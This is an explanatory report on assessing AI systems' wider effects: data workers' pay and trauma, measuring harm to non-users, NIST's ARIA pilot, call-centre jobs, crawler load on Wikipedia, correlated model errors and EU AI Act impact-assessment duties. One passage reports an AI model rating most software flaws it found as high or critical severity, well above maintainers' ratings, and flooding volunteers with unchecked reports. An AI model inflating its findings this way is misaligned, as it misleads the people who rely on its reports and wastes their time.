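Data labellers describe the examples a model learns from, for instance by marking which letters are eviction notices. Output raters compare a model's answers and choose the better one, and developers use those choices in further training. Content moderators decide whether posts, images or conversations break a service's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have 10–30 seconds for each decision.

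Technology companies buy much of this work from outsourcing firms. The client writes the specification and decides how long the project lasts, while the contractor employs the workers. In Barcelona, Telus International moderated content for Meta under the local name CCC Barcelona Digital Services. It laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of Meta's contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Other data workers freelance through online platforms. More than 900,000 use Scale AI's platform Outlier, whose clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026).

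Safety filters can depend on exposing people to harmful material. To train a filter that recognises descriptions of child abuse, a developer needs labelled examples, and somebody usually has to read them. *Queering the Audits* (2026) cites 2023 reporting on Kenyan annotators who earned less than $2 an hour and had inadequate psychological support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes the work of red-teamers, who test a model by trying to make it produce harmful material and then have to document the results.

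Developers can reduce the exposure by reusing old labels or having software sort the material first, but people may still have to check the cases the software can't sort reliably. The benefits assistant could score well on refusing improper requests partly because of work that made somebody ill, and nobody could tell that from the score.

### Surveys and clinical studies

The simplest way to learn about working conditions is to ask the workers. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), 63 data workers answered a question about the problems they faced. Of these, 56 reported low pay, 54 high emotional stress, 52 fear of reprisal for speaking up and 47 a lack of psychological support. Workers commonly reported low pay and stress at both outsourcing companies compared, so these problems were not limited to one employer. But a sample of 63 cannot establish how common they are across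 the industry.

How a study recruits workers also affects its results. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reached Kenyan workers through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. This is a sensible way to reach people whose employers won't cooperate, though members of a collective may have more grievances than their colleagues, or less fear of reporting them.

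Spence and DeMarco used standard psychological questionnaires at a company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 160 of its 200 moderators took part, and 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress. Earlier research that recruited moderators anonymously online had found a rate of 34.6%. The company may be a better employer, but its high response rate also made the sample less likely to overrepresent the unhappiest moderators.

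Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. It is unclear how much of this difference the content caused. The moderators reported how often they saw material they found distressing, and someone already struggling may find more material distressing. The study also did not compare moderators with people in other jobs or include those who had already quit.

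The evidence on support programmes is mixed. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Those who worried about confidentiality scored worse on every measure.

The outsourcing company TaskUs has published more favourable results for its own programme. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 TaskUs moderators who could attend resilience training during paid hours. Their secondary traumatic stress, scored from 10 to 50, averaged 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 after 11–16 months, while burnout rose slightly.

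These averages cover different groups, because only 131 people completed the last survey. Among these 131, the average stress score rose from 20.2 to 21.2, which was not statistically significant. The published averages imply that the other 180 already had higher burnout at the second survey, 19.4 compared with 17.7. Some of them had joined too recently to reach the third survey. But if others left because of burnout, the final average makes the programme look better than it was. Anyone who quit before the second survey is missing altogether.

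Savio and colleagues used no control group. They argue that withholding support from moderators would be unethical, and suggest comparing different support programmes instead.

### Contracts, lawsuits and audits

Workers can also obtain documents that outsiders cannot. Five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria were co-researchers on *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026). They used the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, to request their own records from the outsourcing companies Sama and Teleperformance.

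Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied, but they eventually supplied some of the records. Four workers received a contract or appointment letter, and two also received their non-disclosure agreements. One moderator's job title was "Swahili customer representative". At Sama, one contract renewal lasted a week, and the secrecy terms continued for five years after a worker left. A Sama job description did not contain the words "content moderation" or any warning about traumatic material.

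An employer can hardly dispute a document it supplied, so this is strong evidence of those four workers' terms of employment. It does not show how common such terms are, or how much disturbing material anyone saw. Workers who study their own workplaces can provide some of this missing information, since colleagues may tell them things they would not tell a visiting academic. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in six countries studied their own workplaces.

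Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more, but they begin with one side's allegations. In September 2026 a minority union asked a Barcelona court to cancel the Telus layoffs, calling them retaliation. More than half of those laid off had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. However, the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package. A ruling would establish what happened to these workers but not how often it happens elsewhere, and a settlement might leave the facts unresolved.

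Audits compare a company with a fixed standard. Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It studies documents, meets managers and interviews workers in confidence. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Assessment* (2025) gave Sama 3 out of 10, down from 5 in 2023.

Sama did not grant access to its sites or approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork recruited 32 workers through unions, other contacts and a public call. It found no permanent contracts, even for people who had worked at Sama for several years. Workers described "benching", an unpaid wait between contracts, and said they feared their contracts would not be renewed if they complained.

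In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promised changes, but in 2025 it required evidence that Sama had carried them out, so the lower score does not mean that conditions worsened. Fairwork reports that some had improved. It also withholds a point when evidence is missing, so a low score can result from poor access to evidence as well as from poor conditions. Sama responded to the new findings with 22 changes or commitments, such as paying for compulsory meetings and wellness sessions. It had stopped moderating content in March 2023, so the audit provides little information about that work.

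### Whether the pay is good by local standards

A contractor can reasonably object if a buyer in a rich country judges its wages by that country's standards. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays more than the legal minimum in Kenya and Uganda. Since August 2025, its lowest salary in Kenya has been 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238. Sama says it bases its wages on a recognised living-wage method, but it left dependants out of the food costs. Its pay is below independent living-wage estimates that include them.

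Unpaid hours also reduce hourly pay. A worker who earns $238 a month for a 45-hour week makes about $1.22 an hour, and five extra unpaid hours a week would reduce that to $1.10.

Pay above the legal minimum may still be lower than other local employers offer, so a better comparison would be with what the same people could earn in a nearby call centre. There is some evidence that moderation can be the better job. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. In the United States, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* criticises low pay and unpaid waiting, but also reports that data workers value the flexibility.

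A job is not safe just because people chose it as the best on offer, and their choice means less if they did not know what the work involved. Tighanimine and colleagues report that one moderator had been told the job would involve only translation.

### Indicators and how they fail

| Indicator | What to request | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pay against a living wage | The lowest pay, divided by all hours worked, and an independent living-wage estimate that includes dependants | The figure includes bonuses that few workers receive |
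| Exposure | Weekly hours spent on violent or sexual material by the most exposed worker | An average hides one person who does most of it |
| Psychological support | Paid time for it, who provides it and who can see the notes | High attendance does not show that it helps |
| Contract security | Length of contracts, renewals and unpaid gaps | The figures leave out casual workers |
| Route for complaints | Complaints, their outcomes and whether the people who complained kept their jobs | Frightened workers make no complaints |

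If managers know when an auditor is coming, they can lower the day's targets and choose who speaks to the auditor. Auditors should therefore also interview workers off site and recruit some of them without the employer's help. Secrecy agreements can still keep people silent, so the contractor should state in writing that workers may discuss their conditions with auditors.

An assessment can easily miss workers employed through subcontractors. Fairwork's audit did not cover the 1% of Sama's workforce engaged through a company in India. The assessor should ask for the name of every company that employs people on the project and check the list against contracts and payslips. The assessor should also check job titles, because counting only "content moderators" would have missed the Swahili customer representative.

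Requests for detailed data can also lead to more surveillance. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries against Scale AI, alleging that up to 19 trackers followed Outlier's freelancers and recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. A buyer that wants to know about exposure should ask for totals rather than logs of each person's activity.

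### The law in December 2026

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, on 12 June 2026. It covers online work and companies in a subcontracting chain. Countries that ratify it must protect workers' health, give workers access to their data, and require platforms to explain significant automated decisions that harm workers. The convention takes effect a year after two countries have registered their ratification, so it cannot be in force before June 2027.

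The convention has gaps that matter for data work. Its minimum wage guarantee covers employees, but governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed. By definition, a "platform" must use automated decision-making to organise work, which seems to fit Outlier better than an ordinary office of labellers. The convention also puts no specific duties on the AI developer that buys the work.

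The European Union's Platform Work Directive sets rules on employment status and gives workers a right to human review of significant automated decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting it into national law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). The directive applies to work done inside the EU, so it would not protect a labeller in Nairobi.

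The GDPR can help some workers outside Europe if their employer processes their data in Europe. Companies normally have a month to answer a request, but Tighanimine and colleagues received incomplete files after about four months of correspondence. Fairwork reports that Kenya's Parliament was considering a bill in late 2025 that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour violations, and that 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it.

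### What the benefits office can find out

The office should ask about the workers who labelled data for the language model, perhaps years ago, and those who review conversations from the benefits assistant. These conversations include messages from claimants who describe violence at home or threaten to harm themselves. If the vendor uses a contractor for the reviews and the assistant flags 1% of its 200,000 monthly prompts, the contractor's workers would spend about 67 hours a month reviewing them, at two minutes each.

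| Indicator | Reviewers of claimants' chats | Labellers of the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Supplied: $2 an hour below a living wage | Withheld |
| Exposure | Supplied: one person does 50 of the 67 hours | Withheld |
| Psychological support | Supplied: a helpline, but managers see who calls | The developer's public policy, with no evidence of use |
| Contract security | Supplied: three-month contracts | Not known to the vendor |
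| Route for complaints | Supplied: no complaints; interviews still to come | An audit of one contractor, which may not have worked on this model |

The office can do a lot to improve the reviewers' working conditions. Paying them a living wage would cost $134 a month, less than 1% of the vendor's $15,000 fee. The contract could also require confidential counselling, longer contracts and a limit on each person's exposure. Better conditions might also improve the product. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that strain could affect how raters judge a model's answers, though it has no direct evidence that this has happened.

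The office has much less influence over the conditions of the labellers, whose work on this model is finished. A full investigation would probably cost too much for one city, but several cities that use the same model could commission one together. Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* describes an audit that identifies a client's data suppliers, reviews their contracts and interviews workers. The cities could also contact Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect data workers across countries (Dachwitz, 2026, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*). Until more is known, the assessor should list harm to the labellers as unknown, even if the reviewers' conditions improve.

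## Measuring effects on people who do not use the system

To measure a system's effect on people who do not use it, the assessor has to estimate what would have happened without the system (the counterfactual) and compare that with what did happen. An estimate is needed because no document shows, for example, how long callers would have waited if the benefits office had never bought its assistant.

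Suppose the average wait on the office's telephone line rises from one minute to four in the year after the assistant's launch. If the office cut telephone staff because of the assistant, the assistant probably caused some of the increase. But rents also rose that year and more people needed help, so callers might have waited longer anyway. The assistant's effect may therefore be smaller than the full three-minute increase.

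One vendor's share of the effect is even harder to isolate. If the office would otherwise have bought a rival's product and cut the same staff, callers would have waited just as long without this vendor. The same would be true of the rival if the office had chosen it, so each vendor could truthfully deny making a difference. The assessor should therefore estimate the effect of the office's decision to use an assistant at all, and list the vendor as a contributor without guessing at a percentage.

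### Ways to make the comparison

In a field trial, researchers decide at random who gets a system. With enough people, the two groups should be alike in other ways, so a later difference between them is probably due to the system. However, a trial can harm the comparison group. If an office gives half of its claimants a chat system and cuts its telephone staff, the other half wait longer. The chat system then looks better than it is because the telephone service got worse.

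Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) measured effects on people outside a programme in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, a study of job-search help for young, educated people in France. In each of 235 areas, they randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers who would be offered help, from none to all, then chose the individuals at random. They could then compare people without help in areas where many others had it with people in areas where nobody did. Some of those who got help appeared to have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to jobseekers without it. A trial that randomised only individuals would have counted those losses as part of the programme's success.

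A city that cannot randomise could launch in one district before another. Say late payments to paper applicants rise from 6% to 9% in the north, where the fraud ranking is running, and from 5% to 7% in the south, where it is not:

- effect = (9 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 1 percentage point

A plain before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of 3 points. Difference-in-differences, the method used here, assumes that both districts would have changed by the same amount without the ranking. The assessor can partly check this by seeing whether the districts changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The method also needs large samples. With 2,000 paper applicants in each district in each period, chance alone would produce a gap of one point or more over a third of the time.

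Simulation can estimate an effect before it happens. Suppose the telephone line gets 60 calls an hour, lasting six minutes on average, and has eight staff. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one minute. The office expects the chat to take over 24 of the 60 calls, so it plans to cut staff to five. If the remaining calls still average six minutes, the wait rises to just under two minutes. But the chat will probably take the easy calls. If the remaining calls average eight minutes, the wait rises to 36 minutes, because the five staff are busy 96% of the time. Seven staff would bring it back to one minute.

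The formula assumes that nobody hangs up, so real waits would be shorter and some callers would go without help. It doesn't predict how long the remaining calls will last, but it shows that the office should find out before dismissing anybody.

Some harms are discovered only after a system is released. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Its reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccination could cause heart inflammation, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. The AI Incident Database has collected public reports of harm from AI since 2020, and the OECD runs a similar monitor based on news coverage. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents.

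Incident records can show that a harm is possible and how it came about, but not how common it is. If a database lists 10 wrongful suspensions one year and 20 the next, while the number of claims ranked by software grows from 100,000 to 400,000, the reported rate has halved. Reports also depend on somebody knowing that AI was involved, and a person who applied on paper may not know. Routine monitoring covers such people better because the office counts what happens to every claimant, whether or not anyone complains, but the office still needs a comparison to show what caused a change.

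### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to connect model tests with people's experience through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to plan meals, plan travel, and discuss television series without giving away the plot. These were harmless stand-ins for more serious problems. A plot spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

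The pilot had three levels of testing. Model testing used fixed prompts. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them for realistic tasks. Both groups then filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators judged the conversations.

NIST (2025) published example scores for three pairings of an application with a task. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application was not valid and reliable for its task. The overall score is the highest of the three levels.

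| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Model testing gave the travel and television applications the lowest risk score and the meal planner the highest. An assessor who relied only on the fixed prompts would have underestimated the risk of one application and perhaps overestimated the risk of another.

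In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three explanations for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. It matters which explanation is right, because a user who misses an allergen is in danger, whereas an unrealistic prompt harms nobody. The pilot cannot distinguish between them. Its high scores for the meal planner came from small samples, and only 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers gave their views. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models, because the scores do not account for measurement uncertainty.

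NIST used the highest of the three levels' scores, which gave the meal planner 6.3. An average would have given it 4.2. Taking the highest score is more cautious and stops a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another.

ARIA's field testing has no comparison group, so it is not a field trial. The questionnaire asked how likely testers were to cook the recommended meal, not whether they cooked it or what happened. One fixed prompt asked for a barbecue for eight people. Most of them would presumably never see the chatbot, and the pilot had no way to measure effects on them. NIST has said the programme may later cover broader effects, such as effects on the workforce. The benefits office could copy the three levels and add a follow-up call a month later to ask whether the claimant met the deadline and who else had to help.

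### Call-centre jobs

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls in the previous 62.

Revelio Labs observed the decline, but AI's role in it is an inference. The firm notes that the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. It also reports that call-centre jobs in middle-income countries grew in step with other office jobs until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while the others kept growing.

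This makes a general economic slump a less likely explanation, but the comparison group is not independent. Half of the call-centre workers who change jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work. If two occupations each had 100 workers and five moved from one to the other, the gap between them would be ten, twice the number who moved. The real distortion is smaller because office work employs far more people. AI may also be limiting the number of office jobs, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

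Outsourcing employment has risen in the Philippines and fallen in Jamaica. In the Philippines, full-time staff in contact centres and related outsourcing rose to 1.68 million, according to an industry group's report described in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the sector had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. But *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that job growth there is slowing while export revenue still rises. In Jamaica, outsourcing jobs fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. Industry leaders blame low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026).

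The Philippine increase is consistent with the global decline, because work may be moving there from more expensive countries. AI could still be eliminating jobs in the Philippines, where employment might have grown faster without it. Jamaica's experience suggests that some job losses have other causes, though industry leaders have their own reasons to prefer explanations other than AI.

AI could also increase demand for call centres. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an AI tool raised support agents' productivity by 14%. At that rate, agents could handle the same number of calls in about 12% fewer hours, so calls would have to grow by 14% to keep total hours steady. Cheaper service might bring in that much extra work. An earlier translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, and one economist told Fortune that AI may now be making it easier to trade labour across languages.

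Growth in other jobs may do little to help people who lose these ones. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of workers who moved reached the better-paid technical and customer-success roles that are still growing. To attribute that low share to AI, an assessor would need to know the share before 2023.

### Software flaws and the people who fix them

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they have to check each reported flaw, then write and release a fix, whether or not they use AI themselves.

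By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and fixed 629 of the flaws, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had found a lower share, about 4%, in Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported.

VulnCheck's Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found a similar mismatch about five months into the project, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on Anthropic's dashboard. At that point Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, so the ledger may simply lag behind the dashboard. An assessor should give both figures and their sources.

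Neither figure measures the burden on maintainers. If each report took two hours to assess, the 5,087 reports would take about 10,000 hours, or 15 hours per project, not counting the time to write fixes. The two hours are a guess, and the average would not show whether one volunteer received fifty reports in a week. There is better evidence that the burden exists, since some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and software companies and open-source projects have told VulnCheck that reports are overwhelming them. Anthropic's share of the burden is unknown because many others also send reports.

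The quality of a report affects how much work it creates for maintainers. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of its reports without that check. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. A maintainer who relies on Claude's ratings may therefore put off more urgent work.

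A low share of fixes does not show that the reports did harm, because fixes take time and the flaws existed before they were reported. Each fix protects everyone who depends on the software, including people who have never heard of it, so the project produces external benefits as well as external costs. The benefits are easier to see in larger companies, which have staff for this work. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual.

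Measuring the effect of reporting a flaw requires estimating whether somebody else would have found it, and whether that person would have fixed it or exploited it. Garrity found 18 flaws that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them, so those reports took up maintainers' time for no gain. To measure the burden properly, researchers could compare how quickly similar projects fix their ordinary bugs with and without a surge of reports of AI-found flaws.

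### Crawlers and Wikipedia

AI developers send out crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, to collect training data and look up answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

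The difference arises because Wikimedia stores copies of popular pages close to readers, so delivering them takes fewer resources. Crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, which must come from the main data centres. Per page view, bots caused about three and a half times as much resource-intensive traffic as people did.

The Foundation could measure the traffic directly but had to infer the purpose of much of it. Some bots serve search engines, and some crawlers disguise themselves as ordinary browsers, which makes it hard to charge any one developer for the traffic. Smaller institutions have the same difficulty. The GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with museums and archives, surveyed 43 online collections in 2025. Traffic had recently increased at 39 of them, and 27 of those attributed the increase to AI training bots. Institutions with traffic problems were probably more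 likely to respond.

In October 2025 the Foundation also reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it linked to AI answers in search results and to young people's use of social media. This claim is weaker because it rests on a before-and-after comparison without a control group. If a search engine introduced AI answers in some languages before others, researchers could compare Wikipedia's readership across those languages.

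Wikipedia's readers and writers also gain something from AI. Chatbots bring its information to people who never open the site, which serves the Wikimedia Foundation's purpose of spreading knowledge. Some AI companies pay for fast, organised access through the Foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, whose partners include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their payments may cover some of the cost of crawling.

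### Feedback and shared dependence

An early measurement can miss most of a self-reinforcing effect. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, give the example of a company that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler. This eliminates the queue but also the conversations employees had there, and collaboration may deteriorate long after people stop measuring the queue.

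When each round of an effect produces a further round that is g times as large, and g is less than 1, the total is:

- total effect = first effect ÷ (1 − g)

In the benefits office, wrong answers from the chat might cause 100 extra telephone calls a week. The queue gets longer, some callers give up and try the chat instead, and its wrong answers lead to another 40 calls. Each extra call therefore causes an average of 0.4 more (g = 0.4), and as the cycle repeats, the total reaches about 167 calls. If g reached 1, calls would keep increasing until something else stopped them, such as people abandoning their claims.

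A similar loop could harm Wikipedia. Fewer visitors could mean fewer editors and donors, which could lead to poorer articles and eventually poorer AI answers. The fall in page views is consistent with the start of such a loop, but an assessor would also have to show that it reduced the number of active editors.

Services that depend on the same few models can also all wrongly reject the same people, which tests of a single service cannot reveal. For example, a city's benefits office, housing department and emergency loan fund might each wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants. If their errors were independent, about 5 of 40,000 honest households that applied to all three would be rejected everywhere. If all three used the same model and it made the same mistakes each time, the number would be 2,000, even though each service's error rate would still be 5%.

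Buying from different vendors may not fully solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An advantage of sharing a model is that one correction can reach every service at once. The benefits office should ask which models the city's other services use, and give rejected applicants a review by a person who can't see the software's result.

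### Tracking claimants who never touch the assistant

To measure effects on non-users, the assessor of the benefits assistant should start from the register of all claims, because chat logs cover only users. They should begin counting at least a year before launch, so that they don't mistake seasonal changes for effects of the assistant.

| Group | What to count | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People who apply on paper | Days until payment; suspensions later reversed | Districts where the ranking starts later |
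| People who telephone | Waiting time, abandoned calls and missed deadlines | The same months before launch, and districts that launch later |
| People who get help from the charity | Hours of advice, and how many cases began with a wrong answer | The charity's records from before launch |
| Eligible people who never apply | Estimated share of eligible households that receive support | Similar cities without an assistant |

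The assessor needs to define the groups by people's circumstances before the launch, because the assistant changes who telephones. Suppose 1,000 people call each month. 800 have simple questions, and 2% of them miss a deadline, while 200 have difficult cases, and 10% of them miss one. The overall rate is 3.6%. If 600 of the people with simple questions switch to the chat, the rate among the remaining callers rises to 6%, although nobody is worse off. The assessor could instead follow everyone who had no email address on file before the launch, however they contact the office later.

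To learn how the fraud ranking treats paper applicants, the office should check a small random sample of claims regardless of their rank. Otherwise it cannot measure what the software misses. Caseworkers should not know which files are in the sample, and payments should continue during the check.

To learn why people gave up on a claim, which records can't show, the assessor could telephone or write to a sample of those who started one and didn't finish, and ask the charity to invite others who never started. An online survey would leave out many of the people the assessor most needs to hear from.

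## Meeting legal and standards requirements for impact assessment

The assessor must now fit the findings on claimants, suppliers, data workers and data centres into the documents that laws and standards require. None of the main laws and standards covers all of these findings. If the benefits office is in the European Union, the EU AI Act is the most important of these laws and standards.

### Who must assess effects on rights

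Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and social assistance. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the vendor.

According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do an assessment if they use a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to price life or health insurance, must also do one.

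The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them. The fraud ranking almost certainly qualifies, because accepting a flag suspends a payment. The Act exempts software that only prepares a human decision, unless it profiles individuals. The chat assistant is probably not high-risk if it only explains the rules. The office must therefore assess the ranking but perhaps not the chat assistant. A wrong answer in the chat can also cost a household its rent money, so it would be sensible to assess both.

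| Article 27 requires | What the office could write about the ranking |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Which claims it ranks, who reads a flagged file and when a payment stops |
| The period and frequency of use | Every new claim, until the contract ends |
| The groups that its use is likely to affect | All claimants, including those who apply on paper |
| The specific risks of harm to those groups | Wrongful suspension, with the vendor's error rates for each group |
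| Human oversight | How many files caseworkers have time to read, and their power to reject a flag |
| Measures to take if harm occurs | Same-day repayment, the appeals procedure and who can switch the ranking off |

The third item covers people who never use the software, whom many model tests leave out. But it includes them only if the system's use affects them. On most readings, that excludes the workers who labelled the training data and the people who live near the data centre. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that Article 27 doesn't require a rights assessment for every cloud contract or data-centre investment. Environmental protection is among the aims in Article 1 of the Act, but Article 27 has no item for it.

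The office must send its results to the national market surveillance authority and update the assessment if any of the six items changes. It may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one by the vendor. But a vendor's assessment for another city would not show how many files this office's caseworkers can read.

### The new dates and the draft template

The duty was due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

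Deployers must now comply from 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that buys an existing ranking in 2027 might therefore have until 2030. It has little reason to wait, because claimants would bear the risk in the meantime and the assessment is most useful before the office signs the contract.

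On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with help from the EU's rights agency. The questions follow the six items in Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers can apply until 4 December 2026 to test the form on one of their own systems. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

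The amendments also changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The earlier wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one where the two overlapped. A deployer may now copy in the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or refer to them. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the changes as giving deployers greater allowances. Less duplication is welcome, but an office that relies on cross-references could overlook a wrongful suspension, which is mostly not a data protection problem.

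### Systemic risks, serious incidents and energy

Other parts of the Act concern the companies that build models. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a *systemic risk* as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Noise from a data centre would probably not count, because it does not arise from the model's capabilities.

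A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If the ranking discriminated unlawfully against an ethnic group, the office would have to tell the vendor and the authorities. The last item could cover pollution only if it resulted from an incident or malfunction. The gas turbines in Southaven polluted the air while working normally.

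Developers of general-purpose models must also document each model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know it. They have to give this documentation to regulators on request, but the Act does not entitle customers to the energy figure. The benefits office still needs to ask for it in the contract, and to ask separately about water, which the required documentation does not cover.

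The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists the environment, discrimination, privacy, economic security and concentrated power as examples of what to consider when identifying other systemic risks. Developers have much more discretion over these, since they can consider an environmental risk and conclude that it is not systemic. Signing the Code is therefore weak evidence that a developer has measured its environmental effects.

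### How other instruments compare

Canada requires its federal institutions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions about people. The other instruments here are voluntary. HUDERIA is a method from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is an international standard for carrying out AI impact assessments. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The OECD's due-diligence guidance has already helped to set the assessment boundary.

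| | EU Article 27 | Canada | HUDERIA | ISO/IEC 42005 | NIST framework | OECD guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | If the use affects them | If the decision affects them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affected non-users | If the use affects them | If the decision affects them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workers | Only if the use affects them | Only if the decision affects them | If their rights are at risk | As interested parties | Not a separate subject | Yes, including data annotators |
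| Environment | No item | The decision's effect on ecosystems | Not a separate subject | Yes | Yes, including training | Yes |
| Suppliers | Only as a source of information | Who built the system | Through how it was developed | Sources of data and models | Outside software and data | Yes |
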